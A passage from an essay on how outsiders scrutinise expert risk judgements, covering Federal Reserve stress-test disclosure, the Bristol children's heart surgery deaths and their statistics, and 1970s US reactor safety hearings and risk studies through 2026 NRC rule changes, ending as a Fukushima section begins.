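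Banks also have the confidential, loan-by-loan data that many of the equations need. A bank can run the equations on its own loans and work out its likely buffer, while a university economist can read the equation for mortgage defaults but can't run it on JPMorgan's mortgages. Helping banks in this way was an explicit aim of going beyond the 2019 disclosures, which Aiken and colleagues justified by pointing out that banks needed more detail to see how a change in their business would affect their requirements.

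This imbalance affects which errors publication exposes. A bank will report an error that raises its buffer but has good reason not to report one that lowers it. Unless somebody else looks for the errors that lower buffers, comments will tend to push requirements down even if every comment is honest and correct.

The changes so far fit this prediction only in part. When the Fed finalised the 2026 scenario, after receiving comments and newer data, it reduced some of the shocks to securities and commodities. But the final rules subject banks with large trading businesses to two market shocks a year and count whichever produces the bigger loss, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Campbell reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (2026) that Bowman credited public comments with two new provisions in the final framework.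 The Fed posts the comment letters online, and counting who sent them and what each sender wanted would test the prediction better than these examples do.

Public-interest groups did take part in the wider debate. The most visible was Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Its director of banking policy, Christopher Appel, used to work at the Fed. 鲍 reports that Appel called the test an increasingly hollow exercise and argued that the Fed should use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital requirements. His position is close to Barr's, and people can argue for it without knowing the models' coefficients.

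Better Markets also doubts that the Fed listens to everyone equally. In September 2026 the group sued, alleging that the Fed's top regulator had coached bankers in "secret meetings" on how to comment on proposed capital rules, as Campbell reported in *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process* (2026). The allegation concerns those rules, not the stress-test models, but if it is true, a right to comment is more useful to people who also get advice on what to write.

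Researchers outside the banks can still find errors in the stress test. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the test makes banks look too healthy when interest rates are high. The models count the extra income that high rates bring, but capital ratios only partly reflect the fall in the value of banks' older, fixed-rate assets. The scenario also assumes that rates will drop in a recession, so it never tests a slump in which inflation keeps rates high. Banks are unlikely to complain about these problems, because fixing them would probably raise capital requirements.

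The institute could make this criticism from the scenario's design and the published results, without any bank's loan data. Outsiders seem able to question what the test covers and what it is for, as Appel and the institute did. Checking whether a particular coefficient is too low is much harder without the data, and those who have it are mostly the Fed's staff and the banks. Barr's dissents are valuable because he had access to the Fed's internal work and no bank's capital requirement to defend. When he wrote that the model changes had made the test easier, he gave everyone else a specific claim to ask the Fed about.

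## Children's heart surgery at Bristol

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, babies who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a teaching hospital in the west of England, were about twice as likely to die as those at other English hospitals. Economists outside the Federal Reserve couldn't check its stress-test models because they lacked the banks' loan data, but the crucial data at Bristol were deaths, which anyone can count. For several years the unit's doctors circulated these data within the hospital in annual reports, yet no one stopped the operations until 1995.

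A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, later spent almost three years on the case. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) concluded that around a third of the children who had open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995 received less than adequate care. The inquiry's statisticians estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The panel described dedicated staff who worked long hours across two separate hospitals, with too few trained nurses and no surgeon who specialised in children, and it did not blame the failures on bad people.

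### An anaesthetist counts the deaths

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at Bristol in September 1988. He noticed that operations took longer than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that children spent longer on the machine that pumps the blood while the heart is stopped. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become the hospital trust's chief executive, that the death rate among babies was "one of the highest in the country". The letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance treated it that way. Bolsin told the BRI Inquiry that James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon, then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the matter to outsiders. Wisheart said that no such meeting took place.

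Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then tabulated the operations of 233 children from 1991 and 1992. Over the next two years Bolsin took his concerns to professors of anaesthesia, surgery and cardiology, to managers and to the Department of Health. Nobody told him he was wrong to gather the data, but they told him to check it and discuss it with the surgeons. He never showed it to the surgeons, partly because he was in awe of Wisheart and perhaps afraid of him. According to *Rigging the death rate* in the London Review of Books, the surgeons' supporters called his work the "secret audit" and hinted that its method was flawed. Bolsin had misclassified four deaths, but the inquiry judged his data broadly accurate.

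Other attempts to raise the subject failed for more ordinary reasons. At a meeting in January 1994 that had no chair and no agenda, another anaesthetist tried to check one of Wisheart's figures against his own rough notes. He mixed up two age groups, was told his data "must be rubbish" and sat down. That April Wisheart and a colleague took Bolsin and the professor of cardiac surgery out to dinner. The colleague asked whether there were any concerns about the children's surgery, and neither guest replied. Three days later Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. In a taxi that July, Bolsin handed an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health. Doyle filed it without reading it, but he wrote to the hospital to ask for reassurance.

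In January 1995 the second surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, was due to perform a "Switch" operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. The operation corrects two arteries that are connected to the heart the wrong way round. Nine clinicians met the day before to discuss whether to go ahead. They decided to consider only clinical factors and agreed that there was no clinical reason to cancel. Bolsin dissented on other grounds. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting, and he died on the operating table.

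After his death the hospital brought in outside reviewers and stopped nearly all children's heart surgery. In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines British doctors, found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance (who was also a doctor) guilty of serious professional misconduct. It removed Wisheart and Roylance from the medical register and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

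### Who was supposed to be watching?

Each parent saw only one child's treatment. Parents knew the Department of Health had designated Bristol a specialist centre, and most assumed somebody had checked it. Of the 1,703 complaints the hospital received between 1984 and 1995, only two were about the death of a child admitted for heart treatment.

The hospital's managers could have asked for the overall figures, but Roylance believed clinical questions were for clinicians. When concerns about the heart unit reached him, he relied on Wisheart's advice, and he later asked Wisheart to set up the outside review. In 1992 Wisheart was the trust's medical director, a clinical director and chair of the consultants' committee. The official procedure for reporting a problem doctor went through the holders of three senior posts, and Wisheart had at one time held two of them. The panel called this a "club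 culture". One former director told the panel that a person's career depended on fitting into the club, and that its members took a challenge to policy as disloyalty.

An advisory group at the Department of Health recommended which centres should receive national funding for heart surgery on babies. In 1986 its medical secretary, Norman Halliday, heard that a Welsh professor had ranked Bristol last in the country for quality. Halliday said he couldn't take this further without supporting evidence. In 1992 he received Bristol's death rates, but said he couldn't interpret them when nobody had told him there was a problem.

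The group thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring results, while the college thought that the group or the hospital was. The BRI Inquiry concluded that "no one was doing it". The college did inspect Bristol as a place to train surgeons, but its inspectors did not usually ask how many patients died.

The surgeons also answered that they treated sicker children, a claim outsiders found hard to test. Like the complaints of JPMorgan's traders about their risk measures, it might have been true, and only a specialist could show otherwise. The panel found no evidence for it, but in fairness, the surgeons had no good way to test it at the time either.

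### Telling a bad unit from bad luck

A comparison of death rates has to account for chance and for differences between patients. Aylin, Bottle and colleagues give counts from hospital records in *Paediatric cardiac surgical mortality in England after Bristol*. Between April 1991 and March 1995, Bristol recorded 41 deaths after 143 open-heart operations on babies under one, a rate of 29%. The other ten specialist centres together recorded 356 deaths after 3,176 operations, or 11.2%.

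At the other centres' rate, Bristol would have had 143 × 0.112 = 16 deaths, so it had 25 more than expected. The records lack an outcome for 17% of Bristol's operations. If those babies died at the same rate as the rest, the excess rises to about 30, the bottom of the inquiry's range.

Even a sound unit would not have exactly 16 deaths every time. If each baby independently has an 11.2% chance of dying, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is √(143 × 0.112 × 0.888), or about 3.8. Bristol had 25 more deaths than expected, a difference of more than six standard deviations. The probability that a sound unit would do so badly by chance is roughly one in a hundred million.

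A single year is much harder to interpret. Bristol did about 43 of these operations a year, including those with no recorded outcome. A sound unit of that size would average about five deaths a year, but would have nine or more in about one year in 22. Among eleven such units, the chance that at least one would have nine or more deaths in a given year is about 40%. A surgeon who blames a single bad year on luck may therefore be right. Aylin and colleagues found that analysing one year at a time, using a later study's criteria, would probably have missed Bristol.

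Bristol's doctors had trouble interpreting their own figures. Their report for 1989–90 gave a death rate of 37.5% for babies under one, against 18.8% nationally. The rate fell to 12.8% in 1990, and they concluded that the unit had improved. In 1991 the rate was back up to 30%. The inquiry's experts said that a standard test on three years of pooled data would have revealed the difference from the national rate, but nobody at Bristol ran one. The panel thought there was enough evidence by 1992 to justify questioning the unit's performance, but admitted that its broader verdict on the service relied heavily on hindsight.

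Statisticians also have to allow for how ill the patients were. In the early 1990s, about 5% of patients in England died after surgeons closed a hole between the heart's lower chambers, while 34% died after the repair of truncus arteriosus, in which one large artery leaves the heart instead of two. A unit that did 90 of the first operation and 10 of the second would expect about 8 deaths. An equally skilled unit that did 50 of each would expect 19. Modern risk adjustment uses the procedure, the child's age and weight, and other facts about the illness to estimate each child's chance of dying. Analysts add up these chances to get the unit's expected deaths, then compare that total with the actual number.

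Adjusting for the type of operation made little difference to Bristol's position. Such adjustments are never complete, though, and hospital records don't include details like how well a child's heart or kidneys worked before surgery. Adjustment can also hide bad care. If a unit delays surgery until a baby deteriorates, a model that adjusts for the baby's condition on the day of surgery will predict more deaths, making the unit's results look better. The panel found evidence of harmful delays at Bristol.

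David Spiegelhalter, who led the inquiry's statisticians, told The Independent that there was "clear water" between Bristol and the other centres. He also said that no statistical monitoring system could show why something had happened. In evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which investigated the deaths of babies at another English hospital, he advised against the term "excess" deaths because it suggests that better care would have prevented them, although about half of all units will have more deaths than expected at any time. One possible cause at Bristol was that its surgeons did too few of these operations to become good at them. Bolsin's *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery* cites Spiegelhalter's later finding that low numbers of operations explained only 12% to 17% of the excess.

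Outside experts could also misjudge the unit. The two specialists who reviewed it in February 1995 wrote in the first draft of their report that Wisheart was among the higher-risk surgeons and that Dhasmana compared favourably with the best in Britain. The inquiry's statisticians later found no evidence of a marked difference between the two men's death rates for similar operations.

### Published results and a new kind of regulator

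The panel recommended that patients be able to see how a hospital or a consultant's unit performed. The heart surgeons' professional society began cautiously, with adult bypass operations. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, the society's 2003 report showed only whether each surgeon was within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. This standard is forgiving, because if 2% of patients die nationally, a surgeon with 300 operations would expect 6 deaths but could have 15 and still pass. A stricter limit would identify more poor surgeons, but also wrongly flag more who were unlucky. *The Guardian* then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain hospitals' figures and published death rates for named surgeons.

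The public can now see each hospital's results for children's heart surgery. Hospitals in England and Wales must send their data to a national audit, and outsiders validate it every year, according to *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery*. *Cardiothoracic clinical outcomes*, a web page from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, shows the audit's actual and predicted survival rates for ten centres from April 2022 to March 2025. Since 2016, a separate website has helped parents understand such figures.

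The inquiry also wanted the public involved in regulating doctors. The GMC that heard the Bristol case had about a hundred members, and doctors had elected more than half of them. A reform in 2003 cut it to 35 members, 14 of them lay. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, then criticised the GMC for being too protective of doctors. Since 2009 half of the members have been lay people, and doctors no longer elect any members.

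It is hard to say how much difference this made. Lay members can ask why a hospital has no system for checking its results without having to master the science the way AIDS patients did when they changed drug trials. They also don't owe their seats to the profession they regulate. But the old, doctor-dominated council still struck off Wisheart and Roylance. Its composition mattered less at Bristol than the fact that nobody had brought it a case until the deaths were public knowledge.

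Death rates after open-heart surgery on babies under one fell sharply, as Aylin and colleagues' figures show:

| | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | 1999–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 29% | 5% | 3% |
| Oxford | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| All 11 centres | 12% | 7% | 4% |

Publishing results can't explain this fall, because the fall came before the society's 2003 report. Bristol's death rate dropped from 1995, when a specialist children's heart surgeon arrived and open-heart surgery on children moved to the children's hospital. The national rate fell steadily throughout, probably because surgery and intensive care improved. By the year to March 2021, patients died within 30 days of 1.6% of operations on children under 16, according to NICOR's *2022 NCHDA Summary Report* (2022), though that figure includes older children and simpler operations.

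Oxford's death rate, however, was significantly above average in all three periods, the last of which ended eight months after the inquiry reported. The figure for the last period rests on only 11 deaths, and the unit had itself noticed poor results with one condition and stopped operating on it in 2000. A study of a single year of audit data found no detectable difference between any of the British centres. Oxford suspended children's heart surgery in 2010 after four children died within a few months. Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that units are capable of "considerable self-deception" about emerging problems, and that they should not be left to decide for themselves when a warning calls for action.

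### Can publishing results make experts worse at their work?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021) that making experts justify themselves to non-experts can damage their work. Some of an expert's reasons make sense only to people with similar training. An expert who has to satisfy non-experts can either invent reasons they will accept, which is dishonest, or do only what they can understand, which wastes the expertise. Nguyen would keep transparency because it exposes corruption and bias, but he argues that it does some harm even when everyone is honest.

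Suppose a surgeon thinks that a very sick child has a 60% chance of surviving an operation and no chance without it. The surgeon should operate. If the risk model also puts the chance of death at 40%, the operation won't hurt the surgeon's risk-adjusted record on average. But if the surgeon has noticed something the model leaves out, and the model puts the chance of death at 10%, each such operation adds an average of 0.3 deaths beyond the number predicted. A surgeon who worries about the published figures therefore has a reason to refuse the children for whom expert judgement matters most.

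There is good evidence that something like this happened in the United States. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states, before and after publication. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards operating on healthier patients. Sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, but overall their health got worse and their treatment cost more. The study included heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, which matters because a surgeon can lower the published death rate by refusing dying patients, even if patients as a whole do worse.

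British researchers have found no such shift. Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) studied 25,730 bypass patients in north-west England over eight years, during which surgeons' results became public. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, even though patients' predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. This is encouraging, but the study covered only people who had the operation, and hospitals may have recorded risk factors more thoroughly once results were public.

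Vallance and colleagues (2018) avoided the first of these problems by following everyone in a national audit of bowel cancer in England, including patients who never had surgery. After surgeons' results became public in 2013, the proportion of patients who had a planned major operation didn't fall. Predicted risk stayed the same, and deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. These results are fairly strong evidence against widespread refusals, but they don't prove that publication saved lives, because deaths might have fallen anyway.

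The countries may differ because American surgeons compete harder for patients, or because the British society began with such a lenient standard. No study has settled this, and none of these three covered children's surgery. Publishing children's results by hospital should reduce the pressure on individual surgeons, but it would tell parents less about who will operate on their child.

Nguyen's objection is also weaker against death rates than against demands for explanations. A surgeon with a good record doesn't have to explain a choice of technique to a layperson. The objection is more serious where outsiders have no results to count and must judge the experts' reasons, as with an AI company's claim that a catastrophe is unlikely.

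This kind of distortion affected Bristol's doctors even though death rates were kept from the public. Funding from the advisory group depended on how many babies under one a centre treated. A quarter of the excess deaths were among children who had surgery just before their first birthday. The BRI Inquiry concluded that the unit had delayed these operations, then hurried to do them while the children still counted towards its total.

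## American reactor safety in the 1970s, a public hearing and a risk study

Anyone could count the deaths at Bristol, but in the early 1970s no large American power reactor had melted down, so arguments about reactor safety had to rest on calculations and small experiments. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did or paid for much of that work. Outsiders challenged the AEC's experts at a public hearing on emergency cooling in 1972–73, and a few years later challenged a study that had estimated the chance of a meltdown.

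### A cooling system nobody had tested at full size

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. This decay heat starts at about 7% of full power, so a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. The emergency core cooling system is a set of pumps, tanks and sprays meant to get new water to the fuel before that happens.

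For years the AEC treated the containment building around the reactor as the last line of defence. As reactors got much bigger, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, warned that molten fuel might burn through the building's concrete floor, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1967 a task force agreed that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did. Public safety now depended heavily on the cooling system, but the test reactor meant to show whether it worked was years late, partly because the AEC had diverted money to other projects.

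In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real one. They let the water escape and injected emergency coolant, but steam pressure blocked it, and about 90% flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the test proved little about actual plants. But the researchers hadn't expected the result, so it cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict how such an accident would go.

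The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for cooling systems and said it was confident they were sufficient. According to the NRC's own history, the AEC acted hastily to avoid public doubts and licensing delays. Once the tests became known, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless".

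Opponents of individual plants tried to raise the issue in hearings, but the licensing boards could not simply overrule the AEC's general policy. In one case, a board set aside 10 of 31 objections because they challenged AEC regulations or the cooling criteria. The AEC eventually called a single national hearing, hoping to settle the issue for every plant.

### Cross-examining the government's experts

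The hearing opened in January 1972 before a board of AEC employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups for which UCS did the technical work. Neither Henry Kendall, a particle physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), nor Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, was a reactor engineer.

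They had the AEC's internal documents and the right to question its witnesses. The documents showed that two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in June 1971 that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. The AEC had issued its interim criteria that month anyway. Under questioning, researchers from the government's laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho testified that they also had doubts about the calculations. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named colleagues who shared his doubts.

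The AEC's official position did not show that its experts disagreed. In cross-examination, Ford could ask a witness what he personally believed, which experiment a number came from and who disagreed with it. He only had to show that people who knew the experiments well would not vouch for the official calculations, not that the cooling would fail, and an economics graduate who had read the documents could do that. The public then had two sets of experts to compare, which is what Goldman's novice needs.

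This worked because the AEC and its laboratories had dissenters who answered honestly. If all the government's experts had made the same mistake, Ford would have had much less to work with.

### What the hearing changed and what it cost

The AEC adopted its final rule in December 1973. The rule lowered the maximum calculated temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident from the interim limit of 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and limited how much of the tube wall could oxidise. The tubes are made of a thin zirconium alloy that reacts with steam at high temperatures, which produces more heat and makes them brittle. Companies also had to make pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. They had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate and, for certain pipe breaks, that all the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident was lost, much as it had been in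 the Idaho tests.

Critics had wanted much more. Companies could still demonstrate safety by calculation, without a full-scale test. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had asked the AEC to make twenty plants shut down or reduce their power, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

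The hearing included about six months of sessions spread over a year and a half, and the final rule came nearly two years after the opening day. Ford and Kendall put the record at 20,000 pages of testimony and about as many of written documents. The AEC kept licensing plants under the interim criteria, so the hearing did not halt the industry. But it occupied many of the country's few specialists in reactor cooling, and utilities had to design plants without knowing what the final limits would be.

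The Idaho test reactor finally began simulating large pipe breaks with nuclear fuel at the end of 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than the prescribed calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. The cooling systems were probably better than the critics had feared. But the critics were right in 1972 that the AEC lacked the evidence to justify its confidence, and a forum that acts only after an objector is proved right about the reactor itself may not act until after an accident.

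### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the AEC also began a study of how likely a serious accident was. Congress had to decide whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and the AEC wanted a basis for its advice. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study. The final report appeared in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

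Rasmussen's team could not count meltdowns, so it described each possible meltdown as a combination of smaller failures, such as those of pumps and valves, that happen often enough to count. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the accident forwards:

1. A large pipe breaks. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation.
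2. The emergency cooling either works or fails. If it fails 2 times in 10,000, the core melts once in 5 million years (1/1,000 × 2/10,000).
3. The containment either holds or fails. If it fails in one melt out of ten, a large release of radioactivity follows a pipe break once in 50 million years.

A fault tree shows where a figure like 2 in 10,000 comes from. It starts with a system failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and a valve that both need. The cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, both should fail 1 time in 10,000. If the valve also sticks 1 time in 10,000, the cooling fails about 2 times in 10,000.

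The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. A single cause, such as a fire in cables they share, can disable both pumps, which engineers call a common cause failure. If one pump failure in twenty is of this kind, the chance of losing both is about 6 in 10,000, and the system fails more than three times as often as in the first calculation. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks started a cable fire that knocked out one reactor's emergency core cooling.

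Rasmussen's team analysed two real plants in this way, added up the probabilities of the many paths to a meltdown, and used the results to represent about a hundred plants.

### One core melt in 200 years

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have one core melt every 200 years on average. The table shows how this interval changes if the estimate is ten times too high or too low.

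| Chance per reactor-year | Average gap between core melts at 100 reactors | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 20 years | 78% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 200 years | 14% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years | 1.5% |

The study claimed to be more accurate than that. It gave an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, which would mean a gap of 40 to 1,000 years.

A core melt need not kill anyone if the containment holds, and the study estimated that most core melts would do little harm to the public. Its executive summary, written for lay readers, included charts comparing the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from plane crashes, dam failures and meteorites. The charts made the reactors look very safe, but they counted only early deaths. For the worst accident it considered, the study projected about 3,300 early deaths and about 45,000 later deaths from cancer.

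The NRC's press release put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion. The agency's chairman called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks". People widely quoted the summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

### The Lewis review

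Specialists had already objected to the draft. In November 1974 Kendall and a co-author argued on behalf of UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, that it seriously underestimated the hazards. Gruss (1974) reported their criticism in Harvard's student newspaper, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. The AEC's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) shows that the agency's own regulatory staff commented at length on the calculations and asked for better explanations of the methods. When the final version came out, the NRC said it had received more than 1,800 pages of comments and carefully considered them all.

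Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, wrote to the agency with his misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. The group included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body.

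Lewis's group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. In many cases the study team had too little data, it had no good way to quantify common cause failures, and some of its statistics were questionable.

The group also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent comments, despite the NRC's assurance. The study's thousands of published pages were so unclear that outside experts struggled to trace its reasoning, which hampered their reviews. Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and was not a summary of the report at all.

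On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the agency withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told staff to send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report attached. Although Udall could not have checked a fault tree himself, he could demand that the NRC find people able to do so. The withdrawal still came more than three years after the study was published.

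The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the Electric Power Research Institute's earlier reviews, argued instead that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and could have understated it by a factor of four at most. Even that worst case would mean one core melt every 50 years across 100 reactors. The institute was hardly neutral, but Loewenstein's presence on the Lewis panel makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a group of opponents.

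The NRC kept using fault trees and event trees. Lewis's group had called them the best available tool when there was adequate data, and the agency encouraged its staff to use them more, mainly for comparisons. If analysts underestimate every pump's failure rate by the same factor, their estimate of the total risk will be too low, but they can still tell which of two pumps adds more to it. A regulator deciding what to inspect needs that comparison more than the total.

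### What happened at Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water leaked out. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted, although the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

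The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to this kind of accident. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study showed that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk. In 1978 Lewis's group complained that the NRC's priorities still did not reflect this. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had urged the agency to use the study's method much more widely to find the real weaknesses.

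This is the best defence of the study, and it also shows a limit of the cooling hearing. Both sides there had spent a year and a half on whether emergency water would reach the core after a large break. Cross-examination tested the AEC's answer thoroughly, but it could not replace a systematic search for other ways a core could melt. The fault trees were better for finding those, even though nobody could trust their total.

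Three Mile Island also gave a little evidence about the total. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The probability of seeing a core melt in that time was about 2% if the true chance was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 18% if it was 1 in 2,000. The accident was nine times as likely under the more pessimistic figure. But it was only one event, and it was a partial meltdown, while the study had estimated the chance of complete ones.

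Analysts took uncertainty more seriously in later studies. In 1990 the NRC published an analysis of five plants in which panels of specialists gave ranges for the quantities they knew least about. But analysts can still leave out the event that matters, as happened with the tsunami at Fukushima in 2011. Reviewers who now challenge AI companies' safety cases have to look for the same kind of omission.

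### Judges at the frontiers of science

The Supreme Court limited how far courts should go in making the NRC justify its technical claims. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) it held that judges generally may not make an agency add procedures, such as cross-examination, that the law does not require. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983) it unanimously upheld the NRC's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radioactivity. The court wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

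Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition would suggest nearly the opposite, since experts at the frontier have had the least feedback on their predictions. The court's position is still defensible, because judges know even less than the experts, and a judge who overruled the NRC on how buried waste behaves would be substituting a worse guess. The court also relied on the fact that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why it made the assumption anyway. A 2024 ruling, *Loper Bright*, ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but not their deference on scientific facts.

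### Hearings and independent review in 2026

The United States is now speeding up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to work faster, and in 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set deadlines of 18 months for some licensing decisions and a year for others. The agency has since changed both kinds of licensing hearing and proposed a smaller role for its independent advisers.

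A *contested* hearing takes place when someone with a legal stake in a licence raises an objection that a board of judges admits. New rules for contested hearings took effect on 3 December 2026. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, gives target completion times of 262 days after the hearing notice for the most complex cases, 217 for most others and about 150 for the simplest. The NRC expects the changes to cut the total yearly cost of contested cases for all parties from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. It did not make objections harder to admit, and after public comments it dropped a plan to make objectors present more of their evidence at the start.

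The hearing will also start soon after the board admits an objection, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains. This should save months, and boards can wait if the staff have not reached a position. But objectors may have to prepare much of their case before they can read the staff's full analysis. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* blog says the shorter deadlines will require more work early on, which is easier for a utility with a legal department than for a citizens' group.

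Ford's methods would also be harder to use in these hearings. Oral hearings are no longer the default, and the parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages, according to Gayed. Staff today might record doubts like Rosen and Colmar's in a chat instead of a memo. The comparison is imperfect because the cooling hearing dealt with a general rule, while these deal with single licences, and few licensing disputes would justify 20,000 pages of testimony.

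The law also requires a *mandatory* hearing on a new reactor, even if nobody objects. These hearings used to come near the end of the process and served to confirm that the staff's review was adequate (ExchangeMonitor, *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner*, 2026). In June 2026 the NRC moved them to the beginning and refocused them on "public engagement and information exchange" (NRC press release, 2026). People can now speak while their comments might still influence the review, which is a gain, but they will have no finished review to question. In Bovens's terms, the hearing has changed from a form of accountability, though often a weak one, into a consultation.

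The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards may also lose some of its work. Under a rule the NRC announced in November, the committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, and its members have limited time. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments.

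Whether this weakens independent review depends on who decides what is novel. In the 1960s the committee warned about containment because companies were building much larger versions of a familiar design. The new rule leaves room for "emerging safety issues", which could cover a similar case. But somebody has to notice the issue first, and the committee noticed the containment problem while reviewing reactors that looked fairly ordinary.

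## Fukushima and a regulator that depended on the company it regulated

Critics of American reactors in the 1970s could at least read the government's documents and question its experts. In Japan, hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry knew that engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had found in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and destroyed the emergency generators. The fuel melted in three reactors, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

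The Japanese parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, the first in its history, to find out why. The commission, known as NAIIC, had ten members, including a seismologist, a science journalist and the head of a business association in one of the plant's host towns. It could ask the Diet to compel the release of documents, and it interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

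### Where the regulator got its knowledge

The main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the guidelines that NISA applied.

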